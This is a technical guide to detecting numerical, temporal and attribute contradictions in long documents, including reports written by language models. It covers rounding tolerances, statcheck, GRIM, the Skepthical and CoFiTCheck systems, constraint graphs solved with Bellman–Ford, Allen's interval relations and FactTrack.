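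Other choices that make sense for a timeline would make a checker miss contradictions. TimelineAgent removes events that the text denies or makes conditional, so a checker using its records couldn't detect that one page denies what another asserts. It also uses dates to determine whether two mentions refer to the same event. In the archive report, it could record the delivery on 17 April and the handover on 2 April as different events because their dates conflict. The format also has no place for a duration, so the six weeks on page 11 would not be recorded.

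Hindsight, the system that Latimer and colleagues developed, gives AI agents a long-term memory of their conversations. Its extraction has six steps:

1. Work out whom or what each expression refers to, for example that "my roommate" and "Emily" are the same person.
2. Convert expressions such as "last week" into dates.
3. Record who did or said what.
4. Keep any reasons the speakers gave.
5. Classify the fact, for example as a fact about the world, an experience of the agent or an opinion.
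6. List the people, organisations, places and other entities involved.

The resulting records have separate times for when an event started, when it ended and when somebody mentioned it. The time of mention is useful for contradiction checking because a later statement may be an update. But the published schema has no field for a source span, and the system deliberately combines a whole exchange into one narrative fact. Its prompt asks for as much detail as possible. This is reasonable for a memory that has to answer unknown questions later, but a checker would have to split the resulting paragraphs into separate claims.

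The prompt also requires the model to add the day of the week to every date, but its example, "Saturday, June 9, 2024", is wrong because that day was a Sunday. A weekday copied from the text is useful for checking the date beside it, but if the model adds the weekday itself, it can introduce a contradiction that wasn't in the text.

Hindsight later summarises what it knows about each person or thing. If facts conflict, its instructions are to "note the most recent or most supported one". An agent that needs a single answer can use such a summary, but a contradiction checker has to work from the original facts because the summary may omit one of the conflicting facts.

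## Checking quantities

The check that exposes the staffing error in the archive report takes one line of code, and most quantity checks are about as simple. It is harder to decide which figures should agree and how much they can differ before they contradict each other.

### The main checks

Five checks cover most numerical errors in a long text. Three of the examples below are errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted in astrophysics papers to test automated reviewers. The other two come from the invented archive report, which now includes a budget.

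| Check | What the code tests | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parts against a total | the parts add up to the total | teams of 8, 11 and 9, but 30 staff |
| Percentages against 100 | the shares of one whole add up to 100% | 40% of models are inadmissible and "the remaining 75%" acceptable |
| Ratio | one figure divided by another gives the stated ratio | a job cut from 13 hours to 6 minutes is "200 times" faster |
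| Difference | one figure minus another gives the stated change | a budget goes from €410,000 to €465,000, a rise of €45,000 |
| Repeated figure | one fact has one value throughout | 140 galaxies in the abstract, 14 in the body |

Checking that parts add up to a total works only if the parts don't overlap, none is missing, and they all describe the same moment. In a survey where people can tick several answers, the shares may add up to 160%. If the archive report said that its 30 staff "include 11 scanning technicians and 9 cataloguers", the code could test only that the parts don't exceed the total. The extractor should record whether the text presents a list as complete. Words like "including" and "among them" usually show that it isn't.

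Ratios pose a different problem because people express them loosely. A share that goes from 20% to 30% has risen by 10 percentage points and by 50%, so a report can use both figures without contradicting itself. "Three times more" means three times as many to some writers and four times as many to others. As with vague dates, the code should report a definite contradiction only if the figures conflict under every reasonable reading.

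### How much rounding can explain

Suppose a table lists n parts and a total, all rounded to the same unit u (u = 0.1 if the table prints one decimal place). Rounding moves each figure by at most u/2. The n printed parts can therefore add up to a figure that is nu/2 away from the true total, and the printed total can be another u/2 away on the other side:

|sum of printed parts − printed total| ≤ nu/2 + u/2 = (n + 1)u/2

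A larger difference can't be due to rounding alone. With three parts rounded to whole millions, the limit is 2 million, and a table can reach it. Python by default rounds a half to the nearest even number, so costs of 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 million euros become 2, 4 and 6, while their total of 13.5 becomes 14. The printed parts add up to 12, which is 2 million less than the printed total, even though every figure is rounded correctly.

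This tolerance applies only to rounded figures. The teams in the archive report add up to two fewer than the stated total, which the formula would allow for three parts and a rounding unit of 1. But team sizes are whole numbers and need no rounding, so the correct tolerance is zero. A checker that applied the formula to every sum would miss this contradiction. Each quantity record should therefore include the rounding unit, with a special value for exact counts. Round figures may need a range of possible units, since "290,000 visitors" could have been rounded to the nearest thousand or the nearest ten thousand.

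For percentages, the total of 100 is exact, so the tolerance shrinks to nu/2. Seven shares rounded to whole per cent can add up to anything from 97 to 103. A stated difference can be checked as a sum, because the old value plus the change should equal the new value. With two parts and a total, the tolerance is 3u/2. If the figures are rounded to different units, the tolerance is the sum of half of each figure's unit.

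The limit covers the worst case, in which every rounding error widens the difference, and this almost never happens in a long table. If rounding errors are independent and spread evenly between −u/2 and u/2, the standard deviation of the difference is u√((n + 1)/12). For a table of 30 rows in whole units, that is about 1.6, whereas the limit is 15.5. A difference of 12 is therefore very unlikely to come from rounding, though it doesn't prove a contradiction. It makes sense for the code to use two thresholds, reporting a contradiction above the limit and flagging the difference for review above three standard deviations, which here is just under 5.

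The simplest way to check a ratio is to recalculate it using the ends of the range that each rounded figure could represent. In the original text of the paper with the 200-fold speed-up, the computation fell from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. Thirteen hours could be 12.5 to 13.5, and 4 minutes could be 3.5 to 4.5, so the speed-up is between 167 and 231, which is consistent with "200 times". With the planted value of 6 minutes, the range is 115 to 147. Even if the writer had rounded to 200 from the nearest hundred, the true ratio would have to be at least 150, so the figures conflict.

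Tolerances also show that some planted errors aren't contradictions. Zubeldia and colleagues describe an edit that lowers a galaxy count in a table from 47,279 to 47,269, while the abstract still gives a total sample of about 290,000. A total rounded to the nearest thousand can't reveal a change of ten. Unless the paper also prints an exact total, the new count is false but consistent with the rest of the paper, so a contradiction checker should pass it.

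### Precedents from human-written papers

Psychologists were running checks like these on published papers well before language models could extract the numbers. One program, statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, searches for statistical results in the standard format of psychology journals. This format gives a test statistic and a p-value, the probability of a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect. Since the p-value follows from the statistic, the program recalculates it and compares it with the reported value.

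Suppose a paper reports "z = 2.20, p = .01". For a two-sided test, which counts extreme results in both directions, the correct p-value is about .028, so the two figures conflict. For a one-sided test, it is about .014, which rounds to .01, so the figures agree. Someone has to find out which test the researchers used before calling this an error.

Statcheck doesn't need a language model because the journals' format fixes the position of each number. This makes the extraction dependable, but the program misses any result that an author has put in a table or written in a slightly different way. A language model can extract those results too, but it occasionally misreads results.

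The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means), which Nick Brown and James Heathers devised, needs even less information. It can detect some impossible means without any of the individual answers. If 20 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, the sum of their answers is also a whole number, and the mean is that number divided by 20. A reported mean of 3.47 is therefore impossible, because 69/20 is 3.45 and 70/20 is 3.50.

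The possible means of n whole numbers are 1/n apart. The test can catch errors only if this distance is larger than the rounding unit, which for two decimals means fewer than 100 people. With 100 people, every two-decimal mean is possible; 3.47, for example, is 347/100. If each person's score is the average of several questions, the possible means are closer together, and the limit on the number of people is lower.

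The same reasoning works for percentages, which are more common than means in reports by language models. If the archive report says that 83% of its 28 staff completed a training course, the figures don't match, because 23 people would be 82% and 24 would be 86%. The percentage may refer to a smaller group, since 20 out of 24 is 83%. The flag should include a question about which group the writer meant, because leaving the base unstated is one of the easier ways to produce a mismatch when neither figure is wrong.

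### How Skepthical checks numbers

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, an automated reviewer whose numerics module combines most of these checks in one procedure. The module's published description is the fullest account of the approach among the systems considered here. Its designers clearly worried more about false records than missing ones.

Two models from different families, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, first read the paper independently, and each lists numerical statements worth checking. For each statement, the model must copy at least eight consecutive words from the paper that contain the number, give the number exactly as printed, and choose one of eleven kinds of check. Three kinds cover totals in table rows, in table columns and outside tables. The others cover percentages that should add up to 100, a percentage of a stated quantity, ratios, differences, whole numbers that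 should be equal, agreement between abstract and body, a constant that recurs across the paper, and rounded values.

Code then compares the two lists. It keeps a statement only if both models gave the same passage, the same kind of check and the same number, and moves the rest to a separate list of unverified items. Another model, GPT-4.1, rereads the passage for each remaining statement. It is given the kind of check but not the number the others reported, and must identify the number in the passage. If its answer differs, the statement is dropped. Withholding the number is a sensible precaution, because a model that has been shown the expected answer may simply agree with it.

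For each of the eleven kinds, the module does the arithmetic with a fixed function and no language model. For example, one function adds up a table row and compares the result with the printed total. When a check fails, a fixed rule sets the severity based on the kind of check and the size of the discrepancy.

Finally, GPT-5.5 reads the whole paper again, along with the results of the checks. It looks for quantities that have different values in distant parts of the paper, and for numerical errors that both extractors missed. Every finding must include a verbatim quote, and the module discards any finding whose quote isn't in the paper. The report marks these findings as not mechanically verified, so readers can see which flags are based on arithmetic and which on a model's judgement.

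Under the strict agreement rule, a wrong total never reaches the arithmetic check if two models pick it out but quote different rows of the table, or if one calls it a sum and the other a column total. When Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude trace the errors that Skepthical found in the astrophysics papers, the numerics part of its reviews accounted for 27 of 36 number errors. Other parts of the system found the remaining nine, which the numerics module missed because it never selected the relevant statements for a check, not because it got the sums wrong.

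The figure of 27 is less informative about code than it looks, because the numerics part of a review contains both the results of the fixed functions and the findings of the last model, and the tracing doesn't separate them. The tracing was also a single pass by one model. Still, the figure suggests that choosing statements better would probably help more than improving the arithmetic.

A checker could use code to test the last model's findings. Zubeldia and colleagues do something similar elsewhere in the same study, to decide whether number errors that reviewers reported in unaltered papers were real. One call to GPT-4.1 turns the complaint into a concrete calculation, another confirms that the numbers appear in the paper, and Python runs the calculation. The same steps could change a finding from "unverified" to "confirmed", at least where a calculation can settle the complaint.

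### Finding the figures that should agree

A table shows which numbers belong to a total. A repeated figure is harder to check, because its second appearance may be eighty pages away under a different heading. Pang, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in financial and other official reports in *Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking*. They estimate that over 20% of the numerical facts in such documents appear more than once. In one of their examples, the mining company BHP's 2024 annual report, three tables give the net assets at the end of the financial year as US$49,120 million. A different number in any one of them would be a contradiction.

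Checking quantities takes two steps: matching, which finds mentions of the same fact, and comparison, which tests whether the values are equal. Comparison needs only simple rules. For instance, if a report gave a BHP figure to the nearest million dollars and a letter to shareholders rounded it to US$49.1 billion, the code would add half of each rounding unit (US$0.5 million and US$50 million) and allow a difference of up to US$50.5 million. A difference of US$20 million would therefore pass.

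Matching is much harder, partly because a document with 3,000 numbers has about 4.5 million pairs, far too many for a large model to judge one by one. An earlier system, AutoCheck, dealt with this by first using rules to group the numbers, for example by date. This is fast, but if a rule puts two mentions of the same fact into different groups, no later step can compare them. Even so, AutoCheck reportedly cut the hours auditors spent on this work by 52–68%.

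The other difficulty is that the details needed to interpret a number are spread across the page. The cell contains only 49,120, so the reader has to look elsewhere to learn that this is BHP's net assets at the end of the 2024 financial year, in millions of US dollars. These details may be in a row label, a column heading, the chapter title or a note under the table. Sometimes the reader also needs to know some accounting, such as that a company's net assets equal its total equity.

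Pang and colleagues' system, CoFiTCheck, works in two stages. First, a language model turns every number into an embedding, a list of values that represents its meaning in context. For context, the model receives the whole table, the chapter title, up to 500 characters of surrounding text and the number's position in the table. It processes all the numbers in a table at once, so it doesn't have to reread the table for each cell. A search program then keeps only pairs with similar embeddings, which it finds without comparing every pair.

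In the second stage, a larger, specially trained model decides whether the two numbers in each remaining pair state the same fact. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system reached an F1 score of about 90%, roughly ten points higher than earlier methods. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are.) It took 40.8 seconds per document on four consumer graphics cards. The score measures how well the system matches numbers, not how well it finds errors, so we can't tell from it what share of real contradictions the system would catch.

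To give the larger model some knowledge of the field without paying people to label examples, Pang and colleagues trained it on numbers that are equal across tables, assuming that equal numbers often represent the same fact. This improved the results, but a model trained this way might learn to treat equality itself as a sign of a match. It would then tend to miss the pairs that matter most to a contradiction checker, where the fact is the same and the values differ. This could be tested by changing one of two matching values and seeing whether the system still pairs them.

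A forty-page report by a language model usually has hundreds of numbers rather than thousands, so a checker can use a simpler method. It can group the records by entity and property, as in the previous section, and have a model examine only pairs of records in the same group that have different values, since equal values can't contradict each other.

### A worked example from a published benchmark

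The web page for ConStory-Bench, the set of story prompts by Li and colleagues, has a small table that shows how the checks work on real figures. The last column is not on the page:

| | Generation | Continuation | Expansion | Completion | Total as printed | Total as calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 748 | 429 | 419 | 394 | 2,000 | 1,990 |
| Share | 37.4% | 21.5% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 100% | 99.6% |

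The four counts add up to 1,990, ten short of the 2,000 prompts, and counts are exact, so they have no tolerance. The percentages fall short of 100 by 0.4 points, which is more than their tolerance of 0.2. Each percentage is its count divided by 2,000 (748 is 37.4% of 2,000 but 37.6% of 1,990), so a wrong count probably entered the table before anyone calculated the percentages. In the March 2026 preprint of the paper, the four counts add up to 2,000, which suggests that the error is in the web page and not in the benchmark.

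A check for repeated figures would also flag the number of stages in ConStory-Checker, which the page gives as three in its overview and four further down. The five error categories do add up to the stated 19 types (6, 4, 3, 3 and 3), and all six percentage changes in the table on model uncertainty are correct to two decimal places.

A more interesting case is the preprint's main table of results, its Table 3. For each model, it gives the overall error density and the densities for the five categories:

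| Model | Sum of the five categories | Overall density as printed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.416 | 0.520 | −0.104 |
| GPT-4o | 0.761 | 0.711 | +0.050 |

If five parts and their total are each rounded to three decimals, rounding can cause a difference of up to (5 + 1) × 0.001/2, or 0.003. The actual differences are about 35 and 17 times as large, in opposite directions.

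Checking the table's error density by dividing the average number of errors by the average number of words per story produces a false alarm. The result differs from the printed density because the paper calculates a density for each story and then averages those. For example, if two stories have one error each and are 2,000 and 8,000 words long, their densities are 5 and 1.25 errors per 10,000 words, which average 3.125. Dividing the average number of errors, 1, by the average length, 5,000 words, gives a density of 2 errors per 10,000 words.

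Averages cause a similar false alarm on the web page. For conflicts of absolute time, the original fact is on average 22.6% of the way through the story and the contradiction 48.9%. The difference is 26.3 points, but the page gives an average distance of 29.7%. Both figures can be correct if some contradictions come before the fact they conflict with, because this reduces the difference between the average positions but not the average distance. A checker should therefore record whether a figure is an average, and should not test averages with the same division and subtraction it uses for single values.

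The first mismatch is harder to dismiss because averaging story by story can't explain it. If every error belongs to exactly one category, the five category densities within a story must add up to that story's overall density, and averaging over the same stories preserves that sum.

Other innocent explanations are possible. Errors with no category would make the parts add up to less than the whole, as they do for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and errors counted in two categories would make them add up to more, as they do for GPT-4o. Neither explanation alone accounts for both rows. The columns may also come from different sets of stories, for example if the judge model failed to return a usable answer for some categories. In that case, the parts could add up to either less or more than the whole.

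The reasonable next step is to ask Li and colleagues whether the category columns and the overall column count the same errors in the same stories. That question should start from the table in the final version of the paper, which they published in July 2026.

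## Checking order and duration

One rule was enough to check the dates in the archive report because it was clear beforehand which fields to compare. But a timeline contradiction can involve any number of statements, and nobody can write a rule for every combination of events a text might contain. It is easier to put every statement about time into the same simple form and test them all together.

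### From sentences to limits

The form is x − y ≤ w, where x and y are points in time and w is a number of days (or hours, or years). Dechter, Meiri and Pearl (1991), in *Temporal constraint networks*, showed how to reason with limits like this. An event that takes time has two points, its start and its end. Most statements about dates, order and duration then translate directly:

| Statement | Limit |
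|---|---|
| B came at most 12 days after A | B − A ≤ 12 |
| B came at least 5 days after A | A − B ≤ −5 |
| A came no later than B | A − B ≤ 0 |
| A came on an earlier day than B | A − B ≤ −1 |
| A happened on 4 March | A − Z ≤ 3 and Z − A ≤ −3 |

"At least" produces a negative number because B − A ≥ 5 means the same as A − B ≤ −5. The row for an earlier day assumes all times are whole days. For exact times, *Satisfiability Modulo Difference Logic* (Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2016) subtracts an unspecified tiny amount instead of 1. Z in the last row is a fixed date to count from, here 1 March. Without it, the limits would only restrict the distances between events, and the whole timetable could shift earlier or later.

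These limits form a constraint graph, where each node is a point in time and each edge is a limit on the time between two points. The limit x − y ≤ w becomes an edge from y to x with weight w.

### An impossible trial

Suppose a report contains these statements, perhaps many pages apart. A trial ran from 3 to 15 March. A fault appeared at least 10 days after the start. Engineers finished the repair at least 5 days after the fault appeared, and before the trial ended.

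| Statement | Limit | Arrow | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial lasted 12 days | end − start ≤ 12 | start → end | 12 |
| The repair was finished before the trial ended | repair − end ≤ 0 | end → repair | 0 |
| The repair came at least 5 days after the fault | fault − repair ≤ −5 | repair → fault | −5 |
| The fault came at least 10 days after the start | start − fault ≤ −10 | fault → start | −10 |

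The arrows lead from the start of the trial to its end, then to the repair, the fault and back to the start. On the left-hand side of the four limits, every point appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so adding the limits together cancels everything:

0 ≤ 12 + 0 − 5 − 10 = −3

That is false, so the four statements cannot all be true, although any three of them can be. If the repair could end after the trial, for example, the fault could appear on 13 March and the repair follow on 18 March.

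The archive report's contradiction takes the same form. The handover came 32 days after 1 March. The work ended no later than the handover, lasted 42 days and began 3 days after 1 March. The cycle adds up to 32 + 0 − 42 − 3 = −13, which matches the 13-day discrepancy found earlier.

### Why negative cycles settle the question

A cycle is a route along the arrows that returns to its starting point. Some set of times satisfies all the limits if and only if no cycle in the graph has a negative total weight. Dechter and colleagues credit this theorem to several earlier papers.

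The trial shows half of the proof, since adding up the limits around any negative cycle gives the same kind of false statement. The other half, that a valid timetable must exist if there is no negative cycle, is less obvious.

Demaine and Leiserson (2005), in *Shortest Paths II*, a lecture on algorithms, prove this by constructing one. They add an extra node with an arrow of weight 0 to every point in time, and give each point the length of the shortest route from that node, where length means the sum of the weights. Shortest routes exist because going round a cycle never makes a route shorter. (With a negative cycle, every extra lap would.)

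These lengths satisfy every limit. If an arrow runs from y to x with weight w, one way to reach x is to take the shortest route to y and then follow that arrow. The length of the shortest route to x is therefore at most the length of the shortest route to y plus w, which is the limit x − y ≤ w.

### The Bellman–Ford procedure

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds these lengths or shows that a negative cycle exists. Setting every value to 0 at the beginning has the same effect as the extra node:

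1. Give every point in time the value 0.
2. Go through all the limits. Wherever the value of x is greater than the value of y plus w, lower it to that sum.
3. Repeat step 2 until there have been as many passes as there are points.
4. Go through the limits once more. If any value still falls, the graph has a negative cycle. If none does, the values are a valid timetable.

This many passes are enough because a shortest route need not visit any point twice, and after each pass the values are correct for routes at least one arrow longer than before.

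For the trial, applying the limits in table order leaves the end and the repair at 0, the fault at −5 and the start at −15 after the first pass. Each later pass lowers all four values by 3. They are still falling on the fifth pass, so the account is impossible.

If the report had put the repair at least 2 days after the fault instead of 5, the cycle would add up to 0. The values would settle after the first pass at −12 for the start, −2 for the fault, and 0 for both the repair and the end. Only the differences between the values matter, so adding 15 to each gives dates in March, with the start on the 3rd, the fault on the 13th, and the repair finished on the 15th, the day the trial ended. When the check passes, it also produces a timetable that a reviewer can inspect.

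The running time is proportional to the number of limits times the number of points. A long report with 200 points and 600 limits needs about 120,000 comparisons, which take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second. Testing every group of four limits separately would take far longer, because 600 limits form more than five billion such groups, and it would still miss cycles of five or more.

Dechter and colleagues use a different algorithm, Floyd–Warshall, which calculates the shortest route between every pair of points. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of points, but it also gives the earliest and latest possible time of each event. In their example, John leaves home between 7:10 and 7:20, drives for 30 to 40 minutes and gets to work 10 to 20 minutes after Fred leaves home. Fred spends 40 to 50 minutes in a carpool and arrives between 8:00 and 8:10. The algorithm calculates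 that Fred left between 7:20 and 7:30, a time that isn't in the story. If John had taken the bus, which takes at least an hour, the story would be impossible.

The paper seems to contain a small contradiction. In its solution where everything happens as late as possible, John leaves 20 minutes after 7:00, but the sentence explaining that solution gives his departure time as 7:10. Both times fit the story, so a constraint graph of the two journeys would not reveal the mismatch, but the previous section's check for repeated figures would.

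### Showing the cycle to a reviewer

Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell write, "Inconsistency explanations are negative cycles." If a cycle passes through no point twice, every statement in it is necessary to the contradiction, because removing any one leaves a chain, and some set of dates always satisfies a chain. The reviewer of the trial report therefore needs to see only four source spans and one sum, however long the report is. The code recovers the cycle by storing which limit last lowered each value and following these limits backwards.

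The sum also shows how large the problem is. In the trial, the corrections must total at least three days, though the graph doesn't show which statement needs correcting.

Small sums need more caution, because people count days in different ways. Subtracting the dates gives 12 days for 3 to 15 March, but a trial that filled both the first and last days lasted 13. With that count, the trial's sum would be −2 and the account would still be impossible, but the same one-day change could bring a sum of −1 to 0 and remove the contradiction.

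One wrong date can create several negative cycles, and the procedure needs to find only one to report a contradiction. A reviewer can then correct or set aside the doubtful statement and run the check again. A statement that appears in several cycles is the first to suspect, although other statements in those cycles could still be wrong.

### Allen's thirteen relations

Many texts order events without dating them. Allen (1983) developed a way to reason about such texts that takes intervals of time, rather than points, as its basic unit. Two intervals can stand in thirteen basic relations. Seven of them are listed here, and the other six are the first six with A and B exchanged, such as "after" for "before":

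| Relation | Order of the endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A before B | A ends < B starts | training was over a week before scanning began |
| A meets B | A ends = B starts | cataloguing began the moment scanning stopped |
| A overlaps B | A starts < B starts < A ends < B ends | cataloguing began during scanning and outlasted it |
| A starts B | A starts = B starts, A ends < B ends | training took up the first days of the project |
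| A during B | B starts < A starts, A ends < B ends | the power cut came and went while scanning continued |
| A finishes B | B starts < A starts, A ends = B ends | quality checks filled the last days of the project |
| A equals B | both starts and both ends are the same | the archive closed for exactly as long as scanning lasted |

Each relation can be written as comparisons between endpoints, along with the rule that every interval starts before it ends. This makes basic relations easy to test. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) describes an exact method that merges endpoints that must be equal, then looks for a cycle containing a "<". Such a cycle would make a point in time earlier than itself.

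For example, suppose cataloguing began the moment scanning stopped, all of the cataloguing took place during a trial, and scanning ended before the trial began. The moment when scanning ended and cataloguing began must then be after the start of the trial, because cataloguing took place during it, and also before the start of the trial, because scanning ended before it. The three statements are contradictory together, although any two of them are compatible and none includes a date.

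People make such mistakes too. Sakhawat and colleagues wrote 360 narratives, with a median length of 241 words, and gave every pair of selected events one of Allen's relations. In 32 of them, no arrangement of the events satisfied all the labels. A typical narrative had 17 events and so 136 pairs, which makes it easy to choose labels that look right one at a time but don't fit together. (How well language models extract these relations is a question for the section on extraction errors.)

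### Why "either before or after" is harder

Suppose a text says that four interviews took place between 1 and 3 March, no two on the same day. This is impossible because there are only three days, but the procedure above can't process the statements as written. "Not on the same day" means that one interview came at least a day before or at least a day after the other, and a single limit can't express the "or".

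The code can choose one of the two orders for each pair and test the resulting graph. Four interviews make six pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to choose, and every one produces a negative cycle. Testing 64 graphs is manageable, but 20 choices would give over a million combinations. Checking the interviews three at a time would miss the contradiction, because any three of them fit.

This example is a colouring puzzle: the days are three colours, and interviews that must fall on different days need different colours. Dechter and colleagues show that every three-colour puzzle of this kind can be written as a timeline with either-or limits, so a method that quickly checked all such timelines would also quickly solve all the puzzles. The colouring problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The timeline problem is at least as hard, even if no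 pair of points has more than two alternatives.

Allen's relations have the same difficulty when a text leaves open which of several relations holds between two events. Vilain, Kautz and van Beek prove in *Constraint Propagation Algorithms for Temporal Reasoning* that checking such statements for consistency is NP-hard. Allen's own algorithm is fast and never draws a false conclusion, but it can miss conclusions that follow from the statements, so a checker based on it could accept an impossible account.

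Some sets of possible relations can still be tested quickly. In one of their examples, John starts reading the newspaper before he starts his coffee and finishes reading before his last sip. He may have finished reading before he started the coffee, just as he started it, or while he was drinking it. Leaving open the comparison between the end of the reading and the start of the coffee covers all three possibilities, so the test remains fast. But "before or after" requires a choice between A ending before B starts and B ending before A starts. That choice involves four endpoints, so it can't be expressed as a limit between two points, even one that allows alternatives.

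This result matters less for checking a report than it may seem. The code can first test the graph without any either-or statements, because a negative cycle there is a contradiction whichever alternatives are true. It can then add the alternatives one at a time, going back to the last choice whenever a negative cycle appears. Dechter and colleagues describe such a search, and van Beek calls a similar one for Allen's relations "useful in practice". Dates also settle many choices immediately. If one meeting was on 5 March and another on 9 March, the code doesn't need to try both orders.

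### Vague times and partial dates

"About ten days" has to go into the graph as a range, such as 8 to 12 days, which gives two limits. This can remove a contradiction. If the fault in the trial appeared about ten days after the start and the repair came about five days later, reading "about five" as 4 to 6 makes the cycle add up to 12 − 8 − 4 = 0, so the account is just possible.

The graph covers all values within the ranges, so a negative cycle means that no combination of them is consistent. This is the condition for a definite contradiction given in the section on extraction. But every vague statement adds slack, so a long cycle of vague statements will rarely be negative. A second run with narrower ranges can find doubtful cases, provided the report labels them as possible contradictions.

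A date known only to the month is also a range. If Z is 1 March, "the fault appeared in March" becomes fault − Z ≤ 30 and Z − fault ≤ 0. Software that fills in the first of the month instead will produce false alarms. If another page says that the fault appeared after the scanners arrived on 6 March, the invented date of 1 March conflicts with that statement, although the text is consistent. Two events that happened "in March" have no known order, so the graph shouldn't order them.

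### Order of telling and order of happening

Texts don't always mention events in the order in which they happened. In the narratives by Sakhawat and colleagues, there were about 80,000 pairs in which one event came entirely before the other, and 23.9% of these appeared in reverse order. Only 90 of the 360 narratives were told entirely in chronological order. The share of reversed pairs may well be lower in business reports, since the team wrote the narratives for the study and included some with flashbacks. But even a few false arrows based on text order can produce many false cycles.

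A limit should therefore come from the wording, such as "then", "before" or "two days later", or the tense of a verb. In an example from the same paper, a passage describes an interview and much later mentions that a job application "had actually been shortlisted in July". The reader has to place the shortlisting before the interview, and "had been" signals this step back in time.

Flashbacks also change what later time expressions refer to. If chapter 9 returns to a character's childhood and continues with "the next morning", the extractor has to count from the childhood scene, not from the end of chapter 8. Otherwise, a single wrong link could place the childhood events in the main story's timeline and make the character several decades too young.

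If the only clue to which event came first is the order in which the text mentions them, the code can add a limit and mark it as provisional. A negative cycle that includes a provisional limit is at most something for the reviewer to check. More often, the guess about the order was wrong.

### Rules the text leaves unsaid

Some contradictions can be found only by adding rules that no writer would bother to state. For example, birth comes before death, a report can't describe the results of a meeting held after the report's date, and people need time to travel.

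Suppose a text says that Anna Berg signs a form in Berlin at 14:00 and opens a meeting in Toronto at 17:00 Berlin time on the same day. The checker can detect the conflict only if its data includes the minimum journey time of eight hours. The meeting is 3 hours after the signature but must be at least 8 hours after it, so the cycle adds up to 3 − 8 = −5 hours.

Rules that a person can't be in two places at once are harder to handle because they create either-or statements. If Anna Berg can't chair two meetings at once, one must end before the other begins, but the rule doesn't determine which. Adding this rule for every pair of events that involve her could turn an easy check into a hard one, so it makes sense to add it only where the recorded times don't rule out an overlap.

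These rules also differ in how safe they are. "Birth comes before death" follows from what the words mean, at least outside stories with time travel. The travel rule depends on facts about the world, so the two statements about Anna Berg do not strictly contradict each other, and both could be true in a novel with teleporters. When a cycle relies on a rule like this, the flag should list the rule separately from the quotes, so that the reviewer can reject the rule without doubting the text.

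## Checking attributes that change over time

A story can put a character in Paris in chapter 2 and in Rome in chapter 4 without contradiction, because the character may have travelled in between. The rule that each attribute has only one value, which caught the two different project leads in the archive report, would flag every journey, birthday and change of job in a novel as a contradiction.

Each value therefore needs a validity interval, and the checker needs a rule for what can end it. Texts usually make clear when a value starts to hold, but seldom when it stops. The usual assumption is that Clara, once in Paris, stays there until something moves her. The kinds of events that can end a value depend on the attribute.

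### Three kinds of attribute

| Kind | Examples | What can change the value | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | birthplace, date of birth | nothing | all stated values are compatible |
| Changing by rule | age, years in a job | the passing of time | each value fits the time between the statements |
| Changing by event | location, ownership, being alive | a journey, a sale, a death | something between two different values could have caused the change |

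Fixed attributes need no interval, so a second birthplace is a contradiction wherever it appears.

Code can turn each statement of a person's age into a range of possible birth dates. Someone who is 34 on 10 June 2019 was born between 11 June 1984 and 10 June 1985. Someone who is 39 on 1 March 2023 was born between 2 March 1983 and 1 March 1984. These ranges don't overlap, so the two statements can't both be true of one person. An age of 38 on the second date would be consistent with the first statement. With more statements, the ages conflict if the latest start of any range comes after the earliest end.

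Attributes that change by event are the hardest to check, because a story doesn't have to narrate every event. Readers accept that Clara went from Paris to Rome between two chapters, so a missing journey matters only if the text leaves no time for one. If a house changes owners without a narrated sale, the gap is more suspicious when the plot depends on who owns the house. Death is permanent outside ghost stories and similar fiction, so any later scene that shows a dead character alive is an error unless it is a flashback.

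### How FactTrack follows facts through an outline

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *FACTTRACK*, describe a method that doesn't need a list of attributes. Its timeline is simply the order of the story outline, with no dates. For each event, it goes through four steps:

1. A language model splits the event into facts that were true before it and facts that are true after it. A fact that stays true throughout goes into both groups.
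2. Each fact gets an interval. An "after" fact holds from the end of its event onwards, until a later "after" fact contradicts it. A "before" fact holds from the start of its event backwards, until an earlier "before" fact contradicts it.
3. The system looks for contradictions between "after" facts from earlier events and "before" facts from later ones, but only where their intervals overlap.
4. If there are none, it stores the new facts and shortens the intervals of older facts that they replace.

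An invented example shows how this works:

| Chapter | Event | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clara flies from London to Paris | Clara is in London | Clara is in Paris |
| 4 | Clara takes the train to Rome | Clara is in Paris | Clara is in Rome |
| 6 | Clara walks across Paris to see her brother | Clara is in Paris | Clara is in Paris |

The train journey ends the Paris interval that began in chapter 2, so Clara's stay in Rome doesn't conflict with it. But chapter 6 implies that Clara is in Paris, and nothing has ended her stay in Rome. The two intervals overlap, so the system reports a contradiction.

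Now suppose that she flies back in chapter 5. The system doesn't know at what point in the chapter she travels, so it lets Rome hold until the end of chapter 5 and Paris hold from its start. The intervals overlap for the length of the chapter, although the story is consistent. FactTrack avoids this false alarm with a stricter rule. If a "before" fact holds from a to b and an "after" fact from c to d, it reports a conflict only when

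a ≤ c ≤ b ≤ d

The check flags two facts only if both hold at the end of the earlier event and at the start of the later one. Clara's return to Paris hasn't begun at the end of chapter 4, so there is no flag.

The timeline follows the order of the outline, so it would place the events in a flashback after events that they actually came before. Lyu and colleagues leave stories told out of order to future work.

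#### A model still compares the facts

Code handles the intervals, but it can't detect that "Clara is in Rome" excludes "Clara is in Paris". A small language model does this by scoring each pair of facts from 0 to 1. Lyu and colleagues trained it on 18,702 pairs labelled by GPT-4. At their chosen threshold for reporting a contradiction, its precision and recall on test pairs were both about 60%, again measured against GPT-4's labels.

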